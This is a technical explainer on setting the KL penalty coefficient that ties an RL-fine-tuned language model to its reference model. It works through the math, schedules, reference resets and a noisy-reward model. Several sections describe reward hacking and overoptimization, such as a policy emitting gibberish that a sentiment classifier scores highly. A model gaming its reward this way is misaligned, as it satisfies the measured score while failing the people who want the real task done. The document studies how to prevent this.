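# Setting the strength of the KL penalty that ties a trained policy to its reference model

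## What the KL coefficient does

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one of them. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, and then usually on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. During this stage the model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

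Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from that copy. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is multiplied by the KL coefficient, β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour but limits how far it can change to earn higher scores. β is hardest to choose when nobody can soon check whether the scores are right. For example, a model learning to judge research proposals trains on reviewers' ratings today, but the value of the research may not be clear for years.

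### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained on people's judgments, scores the policy's responses. Most later work follows the form of the procedure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Ziegler and colleagues had a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 write four continuations of each prompt, and asked paid labelers to pick the best. From those picks they trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. They then trained the policy for two million episodes to raise that number minus the KL penalty. The reward model could score millions of samples, though people had labelled only thousands.

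Training for reasoning uses the same loop with a different scorer. For example, in *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, scoring each response with a program that extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward because it comes from a check rather than a learned model.

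The reference in both cases is normally the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. In RLHF that is usually the model after its training on example answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this model as containing fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable. The reward captures little of this, and a penalty for moving away from the reference is an easy way to add it to the training objective.

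### What happens without a penalty

An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows most plainly why the KL penalty is needed. They took a classifier that judges whether a product review is positive and used its output as the reward for continuing passages of fiction. With the penalty, the policy continued a scene at a police station by having an officer look up with a friendly smile. Without it, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" whatever the passage was about, and the classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness only made the gibberish slightly more varied.

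The policy trains on the classifier's score, which is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward. The true reward is what the trainer wants, in this case a cheerful continuation that a person would care to read. Early in such a run the two tend to rise together, because cheerful sentences score well. Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, and the gibberish lies far inside that range.

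Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human labels were too expensive for measuring the fall in true reward, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and trained smaller proxies on its judgments. The gold score in experiments of this kind is a substitute for the true reward and may not closely match human judgment.

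Overoptimization requires a flawed reward, but a perfect reward causes a different problem, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls distribution collapse. If the only aim is to maximize expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, because probability on any other response lowers the average. The paper concedes that this might be acceptable for translation or summarization, where one might want only the best output, but argues that a model that keeps a full spread of responses also keeps a usable measure of its own uncertainty.

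### The penalized objective

The trainer looks for the policy π that maximizes

```
J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

Here x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, r(x, y) the reward for that response, and E the average over prompts and the policy's responses. π_ref is the reference model. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β is the number of units of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

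The order of the two models in the KL term matters. This penalty uses the reverse KL, which averages over what the policy writes. The penalty is therefore heavy when the policy writes things the reference would almost never write, and mild when the policy only stops writing some of the things the reference would have written.

The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls the reward-tilted reference:

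```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, write out the KL divergence from π to π*. It equals KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus the expected reward divided by β, plus log Z(x). Multiply by −β and rearrange, and for any given prompt the objective becomes

```
J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)
```

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest exactly when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior.

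Suppose a model must recommend one of two research ideas. The reference model picks idea A with probability 0.7 and idea B with probability 0.3, and B's reward is one unit higher. The tilted policy multiplies the reference model's odds of picking B by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds of B multiplied by | Probability of B | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
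| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.9999 | 1.20 |

At β = 5 the reward barely changes the policy. At β = 1 the recommendation switches to B, but only narrowly. The policy moves no further because the tilted policy has the highest objective value, 0.42. Staying with the reference scores 0.30, and moving entirely to B scores −0.20, which is the reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 1.20 nats.

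The reference's probabilities matter as much as β. If the reference had given B a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.3, the same reward at β = 1 would raise B only to about 0.003, and raising it to even odds would require a β near 0.14. A response that has zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

In practice, β sets the optimum that training moves toward, and the length of training determines how close the policy gets to it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the exact optimum for their sentiment reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them. After two million episodes, their policies still earned much less reward than the optimum at the same KL, and more training closed most of the gap.

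### The scale of the reward

The tilted policy depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. For example, a gap of two units between A and B with β = 1 gives B the same probability, 0.76, as a gap of one unit with β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only relative to the spread of the rewards.

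Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference, so their β is in standard deviations of reward per nat and can be compared across projects. For summarizing news articles they used 0.1. This is a weak penalty, because in the exact solution a summary that scores one standard deviation above another gains a factor of about 22,000 in relative probability. Using 0.1 with a reward model whose standard deviation is 5 would be equivalent to using 0.02 on their scale.

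The formula also varies between papers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by (1 − β) and the KL divergence by β, with β between 0 and 1. Dividing through by (1 − β) gives the ordinary form with a coefficient of β/(1 − β). A β of 0.05 in that paper is therefore equivalent to an ordinary coefficient of about 0.053, but a β of 0.5 is equivalent to a coefficient of 1.

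### Nats per token and nats per response

Trainers estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response. For each token in a response written by the policy, they take the log of the probability the policy gave it and subtract the log of the probability the reference gives it in the same place. If the policy gave a token 0.5 and the reference 0.25, that token contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy gave the next token 0.3 and the reference 0.4, it contributes −0.29. The sum over the whole response estimates the KL divergence for that prompt. The sum for a single response can be negative, but the average over many can't be, apart from sampling error. Many implementations replace the plain difference with a formula that has the same average, is never negative and is less noisy.

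The reward normally arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues at every token. Some reports therefore give KL per response and others per token, and the two differ by a factor of the response length. For one style task with 24-token continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to target a KL of 10 nats per response, or about 0.4 per token. At that rate, a 4,096-token reasoning trace would have a KL of about 1,700 nats from its reference. If its total were 10 nats instead, the average would be 0.0024 per token.

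The effect of β also depends on whether the code sums the KL over a response's tokens or averages it. Summed KL is the mean KL times the response length, so a fixed β on the sum acts like β times the length on the mean. Conversely, if a trainer applies β = 0.05 to the per-token mean and leaves the reward per response, the penalty on a 1,000-token response is only 0.00005 per nat of summed KL, and it is smaller still on a longer one. If the code also divides the reward by the token count, the penalty relative to the reward stays at 0.05 per nat. Comparing two published coefficients therefore requires knowing which of these the code did.

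Tokenization adds a smaller complication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a rare word split into several tokens collects a higher total penalty. That seems overstated, because the guide itself says the later tokens of a word are almost fully predictable from the first, and tokens that both models assign a probability near 1 add almost nothing to the sum. These tokens still raise the token count, so per-token averages from models with different tokenizers are not quite comparable.

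### Three reasons for the penalty

Authors who use a KL penalty give three main reasons for it, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

Researchers most often justify the penalty as a way to limit reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. A reward model is trained on responses from the reference model or a similar one, so its scores are unreliable for responses far from those. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes nearly the same argument. The sentiment experiment supports it in the extreme case. It is less clear whether a moderate penalty improves true reward more than stopping training earlier would. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting, the penalty affected the gold score much as early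 stopping did. How much the penalty helps also depends heavily on how noisy the reward is. Lambert attributes the penalty's shrinking role in recent training to verifiable rewards, which leave less to exploit than learned ones.

Another reason for the penalty is to keep the policy competent and its output legible. Labelers in the style experiments judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was in effect part of the task description. Shah and colleagues list drift out of the expected language and the forgetting of earlier skills among the problems it should prevent. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) measures language drift in models that answer questions in other languages using English documents. In its worst case, a model trained on reward alone scored 28% for staying in Indonesian, against 56% with a KL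 anchor. In easier settings, reward-only training scored 1 to 1.5 points higher on one judge. The anchor was a separate teacher model, not the policy's own starting point, so part of the gain may come from the teacher.

The last reason to use the penalty is to stabilize training. Hu (2025), in a technical note on estimating the KL term, takes this effect as well known. Shah and colleagues tested it in runs where the responses came from copies of the policy several updates old, a common arrangement in large-scale training because it reduces waiting. Those runs were unstable without a penalty. Of the four ways they tried of coding the penalty, two made the runs stable. The other two did not, and they also caused instability or collapse in runs that used responses from the current policy, so a penalty that is coded incorrectly can itself destabilize training.

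## Four ways to set the coefficient

Trainers can keep β fixed for the whole run, adjust it to hold the KL divergence near a target, lower it on a schedule, or leave it unchanged and update the reference model instead. Each method determines which tilted policy the run is heading toward at a given step, which makes the methods easy to compare.

### A fixed coefficient

The usual way to find a fixed β is a sweep, which means training a policy with each of several values, evaluating the finished policies and keeping the best. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this for models that summarize Reddit posts. They used a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. They tried six values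 of β between 0.03 and 0.08 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and four between 0.04 and 0.10 for one with 2.8 billion.

A sweep over β needs a measure other than the proxy reward used in training. The tilted policy's average proxy reward rises whenever β falls, so ranking policies by proxy reward will select the smallest β on the list if the runs are long enough. Ackermann and colleagues compared their summarization policies using a gold reward model. Without one, every value in the sweep needs fresh human comparisons or a held-out test.

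The β that performs best in a sweep may not suit another task, even when the reward has the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles but 0.03 for Reddit posts. When Ackermann and colleagues rebuilt the starting policy and reward model for one of their settings, they tuned the coefficients again.

Copying a published value avoids the sweep but is risky. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that writes code for graphics processors and had begun to produce repetitive nonsense during training. The trainers added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, a value from another project, and the reward levelled off while a run without the penalty kept improving. They dropped the penalty and limited the size of each gradient step instead, which worked. The evidence against the penalty is a training-reward curve, which shows that the penalty slowed learning but not that the penalized policy was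 worse by some other measure. A coefficient can also be too low. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that, for a Minecraft-playing agent, a high coefficient kept the agent from learning the reward and a low one was ineffective.

A fixed β also doesn't determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. The exact optimum is the same for all of these runs, so the KL probably varied because they stopped at different distances from it. This variation makes it hard to compare two reward models, since one policy may score higher only because it moved further from the reference model.

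### A coefficient that follows a target KL

The alternative is to choose the KL divergence and let a rule find β. An early version comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of samples from the current policy and then makes several passes of gradient steps over that batch. In the adaptive version, the trainer penalizes the KL divergence between the policy that produced the batch and the updated policy. After each update, the trainer measures this divergence, d, and applies the following rule:

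```
if d < target / 1.5:   β ← β / 2
if d > target × 1.5:   β ← β × 2
```

With a target of 0.01 nats, β halves if the update moved the policy by less than 0.0067 nats and doubles if it moved it by more than 0.015. Between those limits β stays the same. Schulman and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 that sets the limits and the factor of 2 that changes β by rule of thumb, and report that the algorithm is not very sensitive to them. The starting value of β matters little, because a β ten times too small needs four doublings to correct.

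"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" argues that no single β works well across problems, or even throughout one problem, because conditions change as the policy learns. Its experiments support this only weakly. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the best adaptive setting averaged 0.74, while fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10 averaged between 0.62 and 0.72. The paper recommends a different method, clipping, which limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability and averaged 0.82.

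Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the distance from the reference model, so that runs with different seeds would end at comparable KL divergences. Their rule is smoother:

```
e = (KL − target) / target,  limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2
β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)
```

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2. β then rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, that step. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after about 35 steps, because ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35. A KL of 20 nats would give the same 2%, since every value above 7.2 nats hits the limit. Closer to the target, at 6.3 nats, β rises by only 0.5% per step and would take about 139 steps to double.

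This is slower than the PPO rule but fast enough for a run of normal length. The style-task runs of Ziegler and colleagues used about 1,950 batches of 1,024. If the rule runs once per batch, it takes about 116 batches, or 6% of such a run, to correct a starting β that is ten times too small.

β stops changing only when the KL equals the target. For a given reward, each β produces one KL divergence at the optimum, and a smaller β produces a larger one, so choosing a target is equivalent to choosing a β. The difference appears when the reward changes scale. In the earlier example of two research ideas, β = 1 gave a KL of 0.12 nats. If someone doubled every reward, a fixed β of 1 would let the policy move 0.45 nats. A rule with a target of 0.12 would instead raise β to 2 and restore the original policy.

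The trainer still has to choose the target KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for vivid description, 10 for positive sentiment, and 8 in a test with a smaller model. They showed that a larger KL divergence earned more reward but produced less natural text. The rule doesn't determine the best balance between the two, so the trainer has to try several targets and again needs an independent measure of quality to compare the results.

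Published targets are also hard to reuse. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses Ziegler's rule unchanged, with a starting β of 0.01 and a target of 0.1. That target would constrain the policy far more tightly if it applied to a whole reply rather than to each token.

This method typically fails by moving the policy all the way to the target KL whether or not the reward justifies it. Suppose a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response. With a fixed β, the policy stays close to the reference because moving away gains little reward. With a target of 6 nats, β keeps falling until the tiny differences in score, which may be only error, are enough to move the policy 6 nats from the reference.

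Adaptive rules have become less common. Lambert notes that TRL, an open-source library for this kind of training, included Ziegler's controller until a rewrite removed it. He describes current practice as using a small fixed β or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, no KL term.

### A decaying coefficient

Annealing means lowering β as training proceeds. The simplest schedule multiplies it at every step by a constant slightly below 1:

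```
β(t) = β(0) · 0.9995^t
```

β halves when 0.9995^t = 0.5, which gives t = ln 2 / (−ln 0.9995) ≈ 1,386 steps. It reaches a tenth of its starting value after about 4,604 steps. If the two-idea example starts at β = 1, the optimal probability of recommending idea B is 0.54 at the start, 0.76 after 1,386 steps and 0.9999 after 4,604.

The effect of a decay factor depends on the length of the run. At 0.9995, β is still 37% of its starting value after 2,000 steps but only 0.7% after 10,000, so copying the factor into a run five times as long makes the final penalty about 55 times weaker. Small changes in the factor also matter. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses 0.999, which halves β every 693 iterations, about twice as fast as 0.9995.

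*KDRL* (2025), which penalizes the policy for departing from a separate teacher model, lowers β linearly to a minimum and holds it there. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) raises β during a warm-up and then decays it to zero. A positive minimum keeps the optimum a finite distance from the reference, but once β reaches zero, only ending training keeps the policy from collapsing onto the highest-scoring responses.

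The usual argument for annealing is that the policy needs protection most at the beginning, when large early updates can destroy skills it already has, and that the same protection later keeps it from improving. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) gives a more specific version. The reward gradient changes direction from step to step, while the KL gradient always points back toward the reference, so the policy eventually stops where the two cancel. Its remedy is to lower β in proportion to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update:

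```
β(t) = β(0) · (learning rate at t / maximum learning rate)
```

When the KL coefficient is proportional to the learning rate, the pull toward the reference shrinks with the square of the learning rate, because the learning rate also multiplies the KL gradient. Halfway through a cosine schedule that decays to zero, the learning rate is half its maximum and the pull is a quarter of its maximum.

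The choice of β sets the optimum of the penalized objective, where the reward gradient and the KL gradient cancel. Lowering β moves this optimum further from the reference model, whereas lowering the learning rate alone leaves it in place because both gradients shrink equally. Annealing β therefore changes both what the policy learns to do and how smoothly it gets there.

Annealing β makes sense if the reward is more reliable later in the run than at the start, as it may be if the trainer keeps improving the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, collected new labels on the current policy's summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, although they kept β fixed. Verifiable rewards, such as a check against a known answer, are about as reliable at the start as at the end, so annealing has little downside, and the early penalty mainly protects existing skills.

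The assumption behind annealing is usually wrong when the reward model is frozen. The reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy drifts from the reference, so annealing weakens the penalty when it is most needed.

### A moving reference

In a reference reset, the trainer replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy and continues training with the same β. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) did this at regular intervals while training models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. Their reward for a correct answer shrank as the reasoning got longer, and a policy that changed too quickly could learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Resets let them keep a penalty on sudden changes without tying the policy permanently to its starting point. They also had to choose the reset interval,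 which they selected together with β by testing which combination gave the highest accuracy.

Some trainers reset when the reward stops rising, but Ackermann and colleagues reset every 200 gradient steps because they wanted training to continue for some time after the reward levelled off. Longer intervals generally helped, but 400 steps took too much compute.

The mathematics of resets is simple if each round of training reaches its optimum. Call the original reference π_0. The first round ends at the tilted policy:

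```
π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β)
```

The symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". The second round starts from π_1 as its reference and tilts it again:

```
π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 · exp(2r/β)
```

Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so after i rounds

```
π_i ∝ π_0 · exp(i·r/β) = π_0 · exp( r / (β/i) )
```

This is the optimum of a single run against the original reference with a coefficient of β/i. Ten rounds at β = 1 end where one run at β = 0.1 would end. The two-idea example, with β = 1 in every round, shows how the policy drifts:

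| Rounds completed | Equivalent β against the original reference | Probability of B | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | below 0.001 | 1.20 |

The fourth column shows the quantity that the penalty acts on, which training software normally records. It shrinks toward zero while the policy moves all the way to idea B, so a trainer who resets the reference needs to keep the original model and measure the distance from it separately.

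The count in this formula is the number of training rounds, including the one before the first reset. Ackermann and colleagues derived the same equivalence and compared β = 0.3 with resets against β = 0.06 without. They expected the two to match after 1,200 steps, or six rounds of 200. By the formula, they should match after five rounds, or 1,000 steps, since 0.3/5 = 0.06. The one-round difference is small here but matters more when there are only two or three rounds.

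The equivalence also explains why β is larger in runs with resets. For their 1-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without them. Seven rounds at 0.3 correspond to a fixed coefficient of about 0.043, which is within the range they tried without resets.

The result describes where training ends only if every round converges and the reward doesn't change. In practice, rounds often stop before converging, and two methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce different policies. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets reached a higher gold reward than a weaker fixed penalty at a similar proxy reward, which the formula can't explain.

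The main danger is unlimited drift. Each reset effectively weakens the tie to the original reference model, even though β stays the same, so the number of resets needs as much care as β. And if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model before a reset, its faulty behaviour becomes the new reference, and the penalty then discourages a return to the original behaviour.

### Anchors and trust regions

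A penalty on the distance from a reference model is an anchor, because it limits how far the policy moves in total from a chosen starting point. A trust region limits how far a single update moves the policy from the version that produced the latest samples. The KL penalty in PPO is a trust region, while the one Ziegler and colleagues used is an anchor.

PPO and similar algorithms need trust regions because they reuse each batch of samples. The samples show which actions worked well for the policy that produced them, and this information becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In the robotics tests, PPO without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39, worse than the random policy, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The clipped version removes the incentive to raise an action's probability above, say, 1.2 times its value under the sampling policy.

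The limit applies to each batch separately, so it doesn't bound the total change. If every update multiplied a token's probability by 1.2, the probability would rise from 0.001 to about 0.5 in 34 updates. An anchor would penalize the whole increase, however many updates it took.

Anchors and trust regions are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike and authors use the terms loosely. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the fixed reference model as a trust region, and *Dropout-GRPO* calls its schedule for the anchor's coefficient "trust-region annealing". Ayoub and colleagues compare their moving reference to a trust region. The comparison is reasonable because resetting the reference after every update would turn the anchor into a trust region, but with long intervals between resets, the penalty behaves more like an anchor within each round.

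GRPO can use either kind of penalty. It originally penalized the distance from a reference model. The version that *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses as a baseline trains models from scratch, so it has no earlier model to stay close to. It instead penalizes the distance from the policy that generated the batch, with β = 0.04. Without that penalty, the error rate increased during training when the reward came only at the end of the task. This is evidence that limiting step size helps when an algorithm reuses its samples, but it doesn't help in choosing β for an anchor, even though both coefficients appear in the same place in the formula.

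A trainer can limit both the policy's drift from the sampling policy and its distance from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO, making four passes over each batch, and also penalized distance from the original language model. Lambert reports that recent recipes for models that use tools over many steps tend to drop that penalty and limit only the drift from the sampling policy. In those recipes, no coefficient directly sets the final distance from the starting model, which depends on the reward, the learning rate and the number of updates.

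## How strong the anchor should be in theory when the reward is noisy

Each way of setting β steers the policy toward a tilted policy at some KL divergence from the reference. To choose among them, a trainer needs to know how much the true reward can increase at a given KL divergence, and how much of that increase remains when the training reward contains errors. If rewards follow a normal distribution, both quantities can be calculated exactly, and they lead to a formula for β.

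### The most a KL budget can buy

Suppose a trainer lets the policy move at most K nats from the reference. Measure the true reward r from its average over the reference's responses, so that the reference scores zero and the policy's average is its gain. The penalized objective never exceeds β · log Z, as the derivation of the tilted policy showed. So for every β above zero,

```
gain ≤ β·K + β · log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ]
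```

If r is normal with standard deviation σ, the last term equals σ²/(2β). It is no larger for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution would allow. Because the limit holds for every β, the tightest version uses the β that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ/√(2K). Substituting it gives

```
gain ≤ σ · √(2K)
```

A KL budget of 1 nat can therefore raise true reward by at most 1.41 standard deviations, 4 nats by 2.83 and 16 nats by 5.66, so doubling the maximum gain requires four times the budget.

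The bound comes from *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), which studies analysts who look through many results and report the most striking one. Such results usually look weaker when someone repeats the study. Russo and Zou proved that the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and I measures, in nats, how much the choice of result depends on noise in the data. If an analyst reports whichever of 2,000 genes correlates best with weight loss, I is at most log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, and the exaggeration is at most 3.9σ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the corresponding bound for trained policies, with the KL divergence in place of I. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) traces the square root to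 Russo and Zou, proves it by the same inequality as above, and adds a cap that grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

The bound depends only on how rewards vary under the reference, so Mroueh concludes that no training algorithm can beat it. The bound is higher when the reference's responses vary more in quality. If a few of those responses are far better than expected under a normal distribution, the bound has an extra term proportional to K.

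Best-of-n sampling comes close to the bound. It draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16 that is 1.84 nats, so the bound on the gain is 1.92σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 draws is on average 1.77σ above the mean.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n was close to the limit throughout, but the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO were well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive sweep of their settings. A policy trained with reinforcement learning and stopped at 4 nats has therefore probably gained much less than the formula allows.

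### A normal model of a noisy reward

The bound describes the best case, in which the policy trains on the true reward. Now suppose the policy trains on a proxy reward p = r + e, where the true reward r has variance σ² across the reference's responses and the error e has variance τ². Both are normal with mean zero, and they are independent, so a response's true reward doesn't help predict its error.

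The tilted policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(p/β), which equals exp(r/β) · exp(e/β). Multiplying a normal distribution of variance s² by exp(x/β) moves its mean up by s²/β and leaves its variance unchanged, because

```
−x²/(2s²) + x/β = −(x − s²/β)²/(2s²) + constant
```

The true reward therefore shifts by σ²/β and the error by τ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. Together these give

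```
proxy gain = (σ² + τ²) / β
true gain  = σ² / β
KL         = (σ² + τ²) / (2β²)
```

With σ = τ = 1, half the variance of the proxy comes from error:

| β | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | Most true gain possible at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 5.66 |

The true gain is 71% of the maximum in every row. This share is the square root of the proxy's reliability, the fraction of its variance that comes from the true reward, σ²/(σ² + τ²). Here the reliability is 0.5, so the share is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. At a reliability of 0.1, the true gain would be 32% of the maximum.

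Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the tilted policy's gain in the reward it trains on is exactly β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the policy to the reference and one from the reference to the policy. They present this as a correction to the square-root formula, but the two agree for normal rewards. The values in the table match the theorem at β = 1, where both divergences are 1 nat and β times their sum is 2, the proxy gain.

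For a fixed β, the gain in true reward doesn't depend on the noise. More noise moves the policy further from the reference for the same gain, because the policy also shifts toward outputs whose reward errors are favourable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that weaker penalties make reward hacking worse, because the error enters their formula for lost true reward as exp(error/β). That formula gives zero loss when the error is independent of the true reward, so their conclusion requires errors that depend on it.

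In this model, lowering β always raises true reward, however large τ is, so independent error with light tails does not by itself give a best value of β. The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy leaves the reference's usual responses, or heavy-tailed errors, where a few bad responses get enormous scores. The lower rows of the table also depend on the proxy's errors staying normally distributed far from the reference, which is hard to test. At 16 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 9 million times more likely under the policy than under the reference, and few trainers would have checked the distribution of errors there.

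### Putting a price on drift

Drift from the reference usually does some harm that the proxy doesn't record, such as lost skill on other tasks or less readable text. The following result is a new derivation from the normal model, not one taken from a published paper. Suppose every nat of drift costs c units of true reward. The net benefit of training at β is then

```
net benefit = σ²/β − c · (σ² + τ²) / (2β²)
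```

The first term grows in proportion to 1/β and the second in proportion to its square, so the net benefit has a single peak. Setting the derivative with respect to 1/β to zero gives

```
β* = c · (1 + τ²/σ²) = c / reliability
```

With a perfect proxy reward, the penalty coefficient β should equal c, the harm done by each unit of drift from the reference model. β should be twice c when the proxy's reliability is 0.5, and ten times c when it is 0.1. The table uses c = 0.5 and σ = 1, and its last column gives the result when the trainer ignores the noise and keeps β at 0.5.

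| Reliability | β* | KL at β* (nats) | True gain | Net benefit | Net benefit if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −8 |

The best KL budget is proportional to the reward's reliability. A trainer who ignores the noise gets no benefit when reliability is 0.5, and a policy worse than the reference when it is lower.

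Setting β too low is worse than setting it too high. At twice β*, the policy still gets 75% of the best possible net benefit, while at half of β* it gets none, because the harm from drift cancels the gain. A trainer who is unsure of the reward's reliability should therefore lean toward a larger β.

The scale of the reward changes the formula. Many trainers divide the proxy by its standard deviation, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A noisier proxy has a larger standard deviation, so this step already weakens the reward, and β then needs to rise only in inverse proportion to the square root of the reliability:

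```
β* (standardized proxy) = c / (σ · √reliability)
```

At a reliability of 0.25, β should be four times its noise-free value on the raw reward scale but only twice that value on the standardized scale.

The same policy results if the trainer leaves the coefficient at c and shrinks the reward. When a proxy score is noisy, the best estimate of the true reward is closer to the average than the score is. In the normal model, a response whose proxy score is 3 points above the average has an expected true reward of 3 × reliability above it, or 0.75 points at a reliability of 0.25. Tilting on the shrunken reward with coefficient c gives

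```
exp( reliability · p / c ) = exp( p / β* )
```

which is the tilt at β*. Shrinking is more flexible, because the trainer can do it by different amounts for different prompts. If some prompts have ratings from four people and others from one, a single β is too strict for the first group or too lenient for the second. Shrinking each group's scores by its own reliability corrects both.

The formula assumes that the harm from drift is proportional to the KL divergence, with a constant c that has to be estimated. One way is to test checkpoints at several KL distances on tasks that the reward ignores, then decide how much true reward the lost performance is worth. If each further nat does more harm than the one before, c has to be the harm per additional nat near the point where training will stop.

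### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The variance τ² in the formula should include only frozen errors, where the same response always gets the same wrong score. Fresh errors vary each time the scorer rates the same response. For example, a judge model might give a response a 6 on one reading and an 8 on another. A trained reward model's errors are frozen, and so are those in a fixed set of ratings that the trainer reuses.

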